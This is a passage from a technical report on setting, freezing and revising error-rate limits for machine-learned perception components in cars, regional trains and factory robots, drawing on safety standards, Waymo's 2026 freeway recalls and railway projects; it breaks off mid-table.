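| SACE | A definition from outside the procedure | Requirements on the system and its subsystems | Left to AMLAS | Only for the system as a whole |
| AMLAS | The system's safety requirements | Requirements on the model and data | Developer | Before training, with later revisions |
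| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Requirements on the AI system and data | Developer | Partly, with revisions in service |
| EASA guidance | Aviation's failure targets | Objectives for development and evidence | Developer, from the target | The target is, the model's limit need not be |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Other safety standards | A classification and suitable methods | Nobody | Not specified |
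| UL 4600 | The developer's safety case | A safety case with indicators | Developer | Not specified |

### What binding rules require

Most of these texts are voluntary, but laws on automated vehicles are binding, and some contain numerical requirements. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system that drives at up to 60 km/h to detect what is ahead from at least 46 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h can stop within that distance if it brakes at 3.7 m/s² after a half-second delay. The requirement is useful for any sensor system, with or without machine learning, but it sets only a minimum range, not how often the system may fail to detect something within that range.

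The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles mentions 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. At an average speed of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million kilometres. The regulation does not divide this figure among the parts of the vehicle, so it does not set an allowable failure rate for a pedestrian detector. But the figure would be a sounder starting point for deriving one than a rate the developer chose alone.

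A new EU machinery regulation is due to apply from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, but it sets no error rate for them. The failure rates in ISO 13849 do not provide one, because they were written for control systems whose parts break down, whereas a model can misjudge an image when nothing is broken.

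The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to declare the level they achieve. For cars and aircraft, the Act applies through each sector's own rules, so EASA is writing its own specifications. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council approved changes in June 2026 to simplify parts of the law.

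None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a learned function.

### Should a standard contain the numbers?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to divide the vehicle's tolerable risk into error rates for its components. The paper argues that this has not been achieved for Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road until the car asks them to take over.

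Another problem with the specification, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), is that it states what developers must achieve but not how they can measure and verify it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins made a similar criticism of SACE and AMLAS in their literature survey, and it is especially credible because Hawkins is the first author of both procedures.

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk are not possible because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes so quickly. The earlier comparison of a country road with a city centre supports this, since the same hourly target led to permitted miss rates that differed by a factor of 1,500. A standard that fixed a single miss rate would be far too strict for one car or far too lenient for the other.

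Fixed numbers also tend to spread beyond their intended use. SMIRK's accuracy limit of 93%, for instance, started as an example in AMLAS. If an example can become a requirement, an official limit would spread even faster.

But the same episode also supports the critics, because SMIRK's developers borrowed a number when they had no procedure for calculating their own. ISO's reply is a good reason to leave out a universal error rate, but a weaker reason to leave out a method for deriving error rates. Aviation separates the two. Regulators set the tolerated failure rate for each class of severity, even though aircraft and their systems differ widely, and engineers work out the limit for each component.

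Standards bodies could do the same for cars by setting a tolerable level of harm and describing how to divide it among components, convert it from a rate per hour to a rate per encounter, and test the result. A better reason to wait is that the published derivations are few and contain mistakes. The lane-keeping formula, for instance, multiplies numbers greater than 1 as if they were probabilities. If a standard had included it, every manufacturer would have had to repeat the error. A technical report, such as the one ISO has begun on methods and metrics, could present a complete derivation for others to check without obliging anyone to use it.

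## How far criteria can be settled before design and testing

Under the published procedures, developers write most criteria before they train a model but can revise them later. They therefore have to decide which limits to fix at the start and what would justify changing one.

### The case for fixing limits first

If a team sets a limit after seeing the test results, the limit tends to be close to those results. Suppose a detector should miss at most 7% of pedestrians, and the finished version misses 8%. The team has a strong motive to argue that 8% is acceptable, because editing the requirement takes minutes while retraining takes weeks. This may have happened in the lane-keeping example, where the final accuracy requirement was looser than the calculated one, partly because of validation results.

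Repeated testing can have the same effect even if nobody changes the limit. Suppose a network's true miss rate is 11%, the limit is 10%, and each test uses 1,000 new images. The network has about a 17% chance of passing a single test by luck. If the developers make five attempts, with small changes that don't improve the network, the chance of at least one pass is about 60%.

Data collection and purchasing also depend on the limits. A data team needs to know the speeds, distances and weather before it sends out recording vehicles, and a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many test encounters. A carmaker that buys its perception software has to put a detection range and an error rate in the contract. If it tightens either a year later, the supplier may need a different sensor, and the two companies have to negotiate who pays for it.

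### The case against, and what engineers report

Developers cannot set a limit for a weakness they don't know about, and many weaknesses appear only during training or use. For example, a team may find that its first trained network often misses people carrying umbrellas. The limit on a model also depends on other parts of the vehicle, which may not exist yet. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has developers revise requirements throughout the system's life.

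Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied what happens when the revisions fall behind. Requirements debt is the backlog of requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, and that someone will have to correct later at greater cost. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for vehicles, and found several ways in which the debt builds up:

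- Developers retrain a model or give it a new task, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, without writing limits for it. The documents then describe a system that no longer exists.
- Software updates arrive faster than engineers can test them.
- A new camera changes the range or resolution, but the change does not reach everyone whose requirements relied on the old values.
- Crash-test programmes and national rules diverge, so a company has to maintain several versions of the same requirement.

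Two interviewees described different ways of treating a limit. A machine-learning engineer said that an update may perform worse in one respect if it improves something that may be more important. A solution architect said that his company calculates accuracy for every scenario and uses the worst result. Without a fixed minimum for each condition, a detector under the first policy could get a little worse at finding children with each release, as long as something else improved each time.

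Saeeda and Abraham mainly blame the difference in speed between retraining and paperwork, and consider some debt unavoidable. They recommend a register of overdue tests, version numbers that link each requirement to its data and model, and safety cases that developers update with each retraining. The study does not test these remedies. Its participants work mainly in and around the Swedish car industry, and interviewers asked them specifically about changing requirements and their consequences. The results are good evidence that the problems occur, but do not show how common the problems are or whether they have caused accidents.

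### What to freeze and how to change the rest

Developers can settle limits that come from the tolerated harm before they design the model, because those limits do not depend on it. Any limit that depends on the design or on measured errors has to stay provisional.

| Criterion | When to fix it | Good reasons to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion for the vehicle | Before design | Regulators or society tolerate less harm |
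| Required behaviour of the vehicle | Before design | Engineers find a new hazard |
| Limit per encounter for the component | When the architecture is settled | The architecture or the encounter rate changes |
| Measure, test method and confidence | Before the first test | The method contains an error |
| Limit per image for the model | Provisional | Measurements show how errors cluster or how many later checks catch |
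| List of conditions, amount of data | Provisional for the life of the system | Tests or use reveal a new condition |

Changing a provisional limit is safe only if the reason has nothing to do with whether the model passed. The following rule would enforce this:

1. Before each test, the team records the limit, the calculation behind it and the number of earlier attempts.
2. Anyone may propose a change, but has to name the input to the calculation that was wrong or has changed. "The model cannot do better" is not such an input.
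3. Engineers repeat the whole calculation with the new input and check that the vehicle still meets its acceptance criterion.
4. A stricter limit applies at once. A looser one needs approval from someone who is not responsible for the model or its schedule.
5. The team tests against the new limit with data that it has not used before.

Suppose a detector misses 12% of images when the limit is 10%. If measurements show that misses cluster less than the engineers assumed, they may recalculate the limit, and the new one could be 12% or more. They should make the same correction even if the detector passes. Teams look much harder for errors in a calculation when the result is inconvenient, which is why the fourth step requires an outsider.

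The boundaries of the operating domain need the same protection. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) set boundaries for an automated parking system. They use hazard analysis and a fault tree to find the conditions that matter, such as fog, lighting and speed. An algorithm then refines the boundaries using simulation runs.

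Some of the refined boundaries make little sense. One rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, but another, with the same limits on fog, light and sun angle, allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules allow the system to operate only when visibility is 2.6 kilometres or less, assuming fog is measured in the same unit as elsewhere in the study. The rules only illustrate the method, but they show why engineers should require a physical reason before accepting a boundary that fits the test results.

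### Safety contracts

A safety contract states exactly what a component promises and under which assumptions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*A* stands for the assumptions, *M*(*i*) is the component's output for input *i*, and *G* is the guarantee. The arrow means "implies". For an emergency brake where each input is a sequence of five images, the assumptions could be daylight and an upright person in the lane within 80 metres, and the guarantee could be that the component detects the person in at least four of the five images.

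When the contract's assumptions are false, it places no requirements on the component. If the person is lying down, for example, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the assumptions hold in operation, and Burton leaves that evidence to other work.

Nobody can prove the contract for every possible input, and a learned component will break it sometimes. Burton therefore replaces "every input" with a probability:

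Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A* and *G* / Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A* ≥ *L*

*P*(*i*) is the probability of encountering input *i* in the operating domain, and *L* is the lowest acceptable probability that the component meets its guarantee. Burton calls *L* an acceptance criterion, although it applies to the component rather than to the risk from the whole vehicle. As with Pai's failure probability, developers have to estimate the component's actual probability of meeting its guarantee from a test whose inputs occur in about the same proportions as on the road.

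Under this formula, a team can also pass by changing the assumptions. Suppose *L* is 0.999, and the component fails in 1 in 2,000 encounters by day and 1 in 100 at night. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, it succeeds in 99.855% of all encounters, which is below the limit. If the team adds "daylight" to the assumptions, only daytime encounters count, and the component passes with 99.95%. The change is legitimate if the vehicle stays parked at night. If it still drives at night, the people it encounters then are in as much danger as before, but the contract no longer covers them.

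### How evidence supports a contract

Burton's causal model follows much the same chain that Abrecht and colleagues describe, from a weakness in the machine-learning model to a wrong output, but adds a step in which downstream software fails to catch the error. Developers can interrupt this sequence at several points, so Burton divides the evidence into four categories.

| Category | What developers measure or change | Example for pedestrians |
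|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | The component's failure rate on representative inputs | Share of encounters in which it misses the person |
| Weaknesses of the model | How errors are distributed and what triggers them | Whether misses come in long runs at dusk |
| Measures during operation | The share of the model's errors that other parts catch | How often a radar detects a person the camera missed |
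| Measures during design | Data, model, architecture or operating domain | More training images from dusk |

Direct measurement alone is too weak to show that a function meets strict limits, because a test samples only a tiny part of what the vehicle may encounter. The other categories make the result more believable by explaining where errors come from and what stops them.

The third category shows why a limit on the model must stay provisional. Suppose the component is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000, and engineers expect a radar to catch 90% of the camera model's misses, so the model is allowed to miss one in 10,000. If road tests show that the radar catches only half of them, the model's limit tightens to one in 50,000, although the component's limit hasn't changed.

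In Burton's procedure, developers start with a contract, collect evidence, improve the design and repeat until the argument is convincing. For many applications, they may also have to restrict where the system operates or accept that it is available less often. The procedure has no formula for combining several kinds of evidence into one failure probability. Burton calls the final inference a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. The procedure also has no rule against relaxing a limit just because the model failed to meet it, so developers would need to add one.

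### Expressing uncertainty about a criterion

Shahbeigi and colleagues' sentence pattern for requirements has a slot for confidence, which the published examples mostly leave empty. Subjective logic offers one way to fill it. It describes what engineers know about a claim, such as "the component keeps its contract", with three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

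*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The prior weight *W* determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. Engineers also choose a base rate *a*, the probability they would assign before seeing any evidence. The expected probability of success is *E* = *b* + *a* × *u*.

Suppose a component succeeds in 98 of 100 independent encounters, with *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5. Belief is 98/102 = 0.961, and disbelief and uncertainty are both 2/102 = 0.020. The expected probability of success is 0.961 + 0.5 × 0.020 = 0.971. The table also includes a second test with the same result. The last row of the table uses the beta distribution that corresponds to these numbers.

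| | No evidence | 98 successes, 2 failures | 196 successes, 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Expected success | 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.95 | 5% | 89% | 97% |

If the criterion requires a success rate above 0.95, the expected value meets it after the first test. But there is still an 11% chance that the true rate is too low, so a criterion that also requires 95% confidence is met only after the second test. The uncertainty *u* depends only on the amount of evidence and is not the chance of being wrong. It would also be 0.020 after 50 successes and 50 failures.

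### CUBICS: separate contracts for separate conditions

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines safety contracts with subjective logic. It divides the operating domain into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations, each with its own guarantee for the component. Weighting the guarantees by how often the situations occur gives an overall estimate.

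Engineers update the estimates with results from tests or from vehicles in which the component runs without controlling anything. The vehicle may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% probability of rain and the detector misses a person, the method adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates approached the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had built in. They then trained a widely used type of object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public set of 100,000 annotated road images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images. The results for people were:

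| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the results from the separate situations, they got the same expected success of 0.653, but with 21 times as much uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from the rarely tested situations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

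Herd and colleagues class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where performance seems adequate but needs more testing. Their results support a harsher conclusion, because even the highest plausible detection rate, 44%, is far below the rate in clear daylight. There are so few people in the sample that the true rate could plausibly be as low as 10%. More data would give a better estimate, but the detector already needs to be improved for fog, or the vehicle kept out of it.

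Estimates for situations with little data are also sensitive to the starting assumptions. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected success in fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but has almost no effect in clear daylight. Wrong weather labels are a bigger problem. If 5% of the clear-day cases were mislabelled as fog at dawn, the formulas would raise the estimate for fog from 0.25 to about 0.61. In this example, the uncertainty would also fall from 0.083 to 0.008, so the wrong estimate would look better supported than the right one. Herd and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence.

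The method has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. It treats missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone directly ahead. It gives old results the same weight as new ones, even if the detector's performance has changed. Twenty yes-or-no conditions would produce more than a million situations, most with no data. The test covered only one component, so it does not show whether contracts for several components can be combined. CUBICS also estimates performance but does not set the required level, so developers still need to derive a limit from the tolerated harm.

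### The burden of proving that failures are rare

Strict limits are hard to confirm because a test has to run long enough for failures to have had a chance to occur. If failures happen independently at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, developers need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

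*T* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years of continuous driving. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Limit per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 82 years |

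If one failure occurs during the test, the hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour rise from 300 million to about 470 million. A software update may also invalidate the earlier hours, since the new version can fail where the old one did not. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 14 million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph, less than a twentieth of the 300 million. Pai's aircraft test could use far fewer samples, 26,393 images, because it only had to confirm an error rate of about one in ten.

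Subjective logic has the same problem. With the neutral prior used above, the expected failure probability after *n* encounters without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2). Reducing this to a limit of one in a million takes nearly a million such encounters, and 95% confidence that the true probability is below the limit takes about three million. Engineers can start from a more optimistic prior and collect less data, but then the argument depends mostly on that prior.

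Developers can reduce the testing needed to confirm a strict limit on missed detections by dividing the limit between sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Confirming each sensor's limit takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, while confirming the combined limit directly would take about three million. But the misses may not be independent. If one camera miss in 100 has a cause that also makes the radar miss, the joint rate rises to about one in 90,000, eleven times the intended rate. A test of 3,000 encounters would probably not reveal this.

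Developers therefore have to derive the strictest limits from the tolerated harm, because no test results available before release are precise enough to set or confirm them. They can test the criteria below these limits, but they have to keep checking assumptions such as independence once the vehicles are in service.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Use can expose a missing or inadequate criterion, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars in 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

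Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on 3,871 cars. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, slow down when it might be in one, and give the zone more weight relative to other hazards. The last change matters because Waymo attributed the May events partly to cars prioritising the avoidance of other hazards. A stricter limit on the sign or cone detector would not have prevented those events. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June and that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

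The problem recurred, and Waymo's next recall covered eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In one case, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into closed lanes despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

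A criterion based only on crashes would have missed the danger, because no crashes occurred. A more useful criterion would require the car not to enter a closed lane or ramp, and would limit the number of entries per closure encountered. The public figures include 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, each within about 40 days, but not the number of closures the cars encountered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June update helped.

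The entries also came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure, so testers should not count each car's encounter with a closure as an independent trial. If the limit were one entry in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 independent closures without an entry to have 95% confidence that it met the limit.

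Before letting Waymo's cars back on freeways, California's motor vehicle department wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. As Potter describes it, the department has specified what the cars must do and some of the conditions, but not how reliability will be measured or what level is acceptable. If Waymo proposes that level itself, it should do so before testing the new software.

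Waymo has removed freeways from its driverless operating domain for now. In terms of a safety contract, this narrows the assumptions, which is legitimate because the cars no longer drive there without a human. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On those drives, Waymo can count how many closures the cars meet and how many they would have entered.

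## What carries over from one industry to another

Most published derivations concern cars. Developers of trains, factory machines and medical software would save a lot of work if they could reuse them, but a limit right for a road may be far too loose or needlessly strict elsewhere. A derivation has six layers, and some transfer much better than others.

| Layer | Example | How well it transfers |
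|---|---|---|
| Steps | From hazard to component, model and data | Well, but engineers have to repeat the work at each step |
| Argument patterns | A safety-case template with blanks | Well, if every claim still makes sense |
| Lists of concerns | Wrong labels, lack of robustness | Well as a starting point, less well as a ranking |
| Formulas | Stopping distance, failures per encounter | Fully, where their assumptions hold |
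| Numerical limits | At most one missed sign in 5,000 | Hardly ever |
| Data and test results | Street images, a measured miss rate | Data may help with training, but old results say little about a new use |

### AMLAS in hospitals and wildfire alerts

The York researchers wrote AMLAS for any industry, so its use outside cars is a good test of the steps and argument patterns. Paterson and colleagues describe several applications, including the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team following the AMLAS steps found it very hard to define the scope and the safety requirements. Everyone agrees on what a collision is, but whether a dose is unsafe depends on the patient and on a highly unpredictable illness. Doctors, developers and safety engineers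 had to define unsafe treatments together before they could work out how the model might contribute to them.

Another team applied all of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system. The system's two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one, much like SMIRK's missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

A third application, a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, is already in clinical use. That use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system can correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team revised the hazard analysis. No list of hazards from cars would have included this one, but by following the same steps, the team knew where to add it.

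The argument patterns are templates with gaps. One is used to argue that the component still meets its safety requirements after installation in the finished product, and developers fill in the hardware, the assumptions and the test results. The wording suits a hospital computer as well as a car. Paterson and colleagues say that such reuse saves effort and spreads good practice, but warn that using a pattern inappropriately can be dangerous. A completed template can look convincing even when its claims don't fit the system.

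Researchers have also drawn on SACE, York's procedure for whole systems, to develop a method for light rail (*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, 2024). The rail system in the study uses cameras to detect obstacles, but it is hypothetical, which limits what the study can test.

None of these studies compares a team that used the York procedures with one that did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which they expect to give qualitative results. They point to the SMIRK study by Borg and colleagues as independent evidence. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) observe that SMIRK's safety case is huge despite its very narrow operating domain, and that it is unclear whether the case is complete.

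### A driverless regional train

The most thorough attempt to move road-vehicle methods to another industry is safe.trAIn, a German project led by Siemens that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. The track detector described earlier was one of its components. Driverless metros already run on closed tracks, but a regional train may meet people, fallen trees or cars, which the driver has so far had to watch for.

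The driverless regional train project described by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* borrowed a good deal from the car industry. It dealt first with people on the track, because the available data and knowledge came mainly from that industry, and turned to large obstacles in its second half. The team also adapted carmakers' combination of cameras and lidar, and based its list of 22 safety concerns partly on Bosch's. For the development process, it combined AMLAS with the railway's own standards.

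Those standards still worked for the train as a whole. Röhrig (2025), who assessed the project's safety case for the testing company TÜV Rheinland, found in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* that the rules for vehicle functions apply unchanged whether or not a component uses machine learning. The difficulty is at the component level. The project reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, but for most of them there was too little experience to recommend how to apply them at a given integrity level. EN 50716, the railway software standard, advises against machine learning at every level from 1 to 4, so developers who use it anyway must justify each use.

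#### A new limit

The train project described in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) could not borrow its numerical limit from cars. Its target is "overall as good as driver", and it permits a 1% probability of failure each time the function is needed. A limit per encounter suits a train because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, according to Meller and colleagues. In IEC 61508, 1% per use is the upper limit of safety integrity level 2, the level the project also chose.

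Zeller equates this probability with the share of obstacles that the system misses in a set of test scenarios. This works if each encounter counts once and the scenarios resemble real ones. Developers would then need only about 300 independent encounters without a miss to have 95% confidence in the limit. But a single train would take more than 300 years to meet that many obstacles, so developers have to stage or simulate the encounters.

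"As good as a driver" is also hard to define. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, say that a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to fairly strict requirements. But they cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility. An automated train has the same brakes as one with a driver, so it also cannot stop for someone who steps out just in front of it. The 1% makes sense only if the criterion specifies which encounters count, for example those in which the person is on the track while the train can still stop.

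European Union rules allow a simplified approval for computer vision on driverless trains if its functions are similar to those of the driver it replaces, so better measurements of drivers would help. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) contains 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and colour contrasts.

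#### What the assessors found

Zeller and Schnitzer found suitable methods for many of the 22 concerns. The project could not show that it had dealt with four others: the gap between synthetic and real images, rare cases, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. Röhrig considers the general method promising but the safety case not yet convincing. One weak point he names is the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the part the project could not take over from cars.

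Safety reasoning can fail to carry over even within one industry. ATO-Risk, an earlier German study, analysed the risks of driverless trains. Meller and colleagues say its results confirmed level 2 for safe.trAIn, but Röhrig found that its reasoning did not fully apply. ATO-Risk lets engineers relax a requirement if other safeguards reduce the risk, and one argument for those safeguards relies on regular tests. These tests find parts that have worn out since the last inspection, but they are much less useful against an error that a network has had from the start.

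The project partners also disagree about how much others can reuse. In *Safe.trAIn*, written for the standards body DIN, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) say that two new specifications ensure that the results transfer to other applications. Röhrig says that the procedure cannot simply be transferred at present. The claims concern different parts of the work. One specification defines terms for AI in railways and the other describes how to specify a railway operating domain, and other projects can easily adopt both. But the safety argument was tailored to this train, and Röhrig expects future projects to need their own.

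### People near a robot arm

A factory robot usually works behind a fence or moves slowly so that it cannot hurt anyone. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues propose using cameras instead. Three ceiling cameras monitor the area around a robot arm, which stops when a learned model detects a person but keeps working when an automated transport vehicle passes.

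Kurzidem and colleagues found no factory standard that explains how to develop such a model, so they used the development cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification. They also structured their operating domain like PAS 1883, a British specification for automated vehicles, but had to change the content. They took the air quality, temperatures and body sizes from industrial standards, and assumed that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s and move their arms and legs at up to 2 m/s.

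The limit comes from machinery standards as well. Kurzidem and colleagues chose performance level b, which permits fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On a deliberately difficult test set, the model missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They then looked for the number of consecutive images *n* that would make up for this:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which gives *n* ≥ 9

This is a simpler version of the calculation for airport signs, in which one detection in nine images is enough to stop the robot. However, the left side is a probability per group of nine images, while the right side is a rate per hour. Nine images give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the hourly limit only if people enter the area no more than about twice an hour. At 60 entries an hour, the robot would need 12 images.

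As Kurzidem and colleagues recognise, the assumption of independent misses is a bigger problem than the mismatch in units, which is easy to repair. Their model has trouble detecting a worker who bends down to tie a shoe or is hidden behind a box, and it would probably miss such a worker in many images in a row. If it misses the worker in every image during one entry out of 1,000, the failure probability is about 250 times the calculated one, however many images the robot uses.

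The rule that one detection is enough also depends on the setting. A single false detection stops the robot, which wastes some production time. On a train, the same rule would trigger the brakes whenever a flicker in the image caused a false detection.

Kurzidem and colleagues started from a road-vehicle specification. Their experience suggests that its steps were useful, but they could not use it to determine how good the model had to be. They consider it impossible to set definite performance requirements at the outset and prefer to refine them with each cycle. They do not measure how much work they saved by starting from the specification.

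### One testing process for stop signs and railway tracks

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) applied the same process to a car's stop-sign detector and a train's track detector. Developers choose a measure of data quality, add test images where the data fall short, and check whether the model does worse on the new images. If it does, they have found a weakness. They then repeat the process with another measure.

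| | Stop signs | Railway tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Share of signs missed | Overlap between marked and true areas |
| Original test images | 3.3% | 58% |
| With the missing weather added | 32.6%, with snow | 44%, with fog |

(For stop signs, a higher figure is worse. For tracks, a lower one is.)

The process and the software tools carried over without difficulty, but Sahu and Carlan had to change the performance measure and the conditions. In both cases, the process and tools revealed a serious weakness. The railway images already contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labelled features, a coverage of 99.7%, but this figure did not account for fog, because fog was not among the labels. A coverage measure can be moved to a new industry quickly and still give a misleading result until somebody who knows that industry has written the list of conditions.

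The study is limited mainly because Sahu and Carlan created the snow and fog artificially and did not compare the process with one designed for a single industry. The process also takes the safety requirements as given. It can show that a detector misses a third of stop signs in snow, but not how many misses are acceptable.

### Moving a person detector to a train and a factory vehicle

Suppose a company has a detector that recognises people in front of a car, and wants to sell it for use on a regional train and on a small factory transport vehicle. The speeds and braking rates below are assumptions. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. Each vehicle needs half a second to react.

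| | Car | Train | Factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 120 km/h | 1.5 m/s |
| Braking rate | 6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Braking distance | 16 m | 617 m | 1.1 m |
| With reaction time | 23 m | 634 m | 1.9 m |
| Height of an adult in the image at that distance | 100 pixels | 4 pixels | 1,230 pixels |

The train's distance is realistic, since safe.trAIn required a range of 600 metres, and a train with these brakes travelling at about 117 km/h could stop within that distance.

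The figures in the last row are based on using the same camera on all three vehicles. A detector trained on people 100 pixels tall is unlikely to recognise one who is four pixels tall, so the train needs a camera with a much longer lens, and the detector needs new training images to match. In the factory, a worker two metres away would not fit into an ordinary high-definition image, which is 1,080 pixels high, so the detector has to recognise people from parts of their bodies.

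A longer lens has a narrower view, so it can miss the track on a curve. On a curve with a radius of one kilometre, the track 634 metres ahead lies almost 200 metres to the side. At the car's 23 metres, a lane on the same curve lies only 26 centimetres to the side. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, names detection distance as one difference between road and rail. The other is that a train must determine whether an obstacle is on its own track. A train has no reason to brake for someone on the next track, so "detects a person ahead" is not the right property for rail.

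People also move while the vehicle approaches. When the train reaches the last point from which it can stop, it is still 19 seconds away. Someone standing 30 metres from the track could walk onto it in that time, and a detector that covers only the track could not prevent the collision. In the factory, the vehicle takes two seconds to stop. A worker approaching it at 1.6 m/s walks 3.2 metres in that time, which is farther than the vehicle travels, so the detector needs a range of about 5 metres instead of 1.9.

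#### How the permitted miss rate changes

The car's figures in the next table come from the invented city example in the section on acceptable risk. The train's limit comes from safe.trAIn, with one encounter a year. The factory vehicle has the limit that Kurzidem and colleagues used for their robot arm, and an assumed ten encounters an hour.

| | Car | Train | Factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
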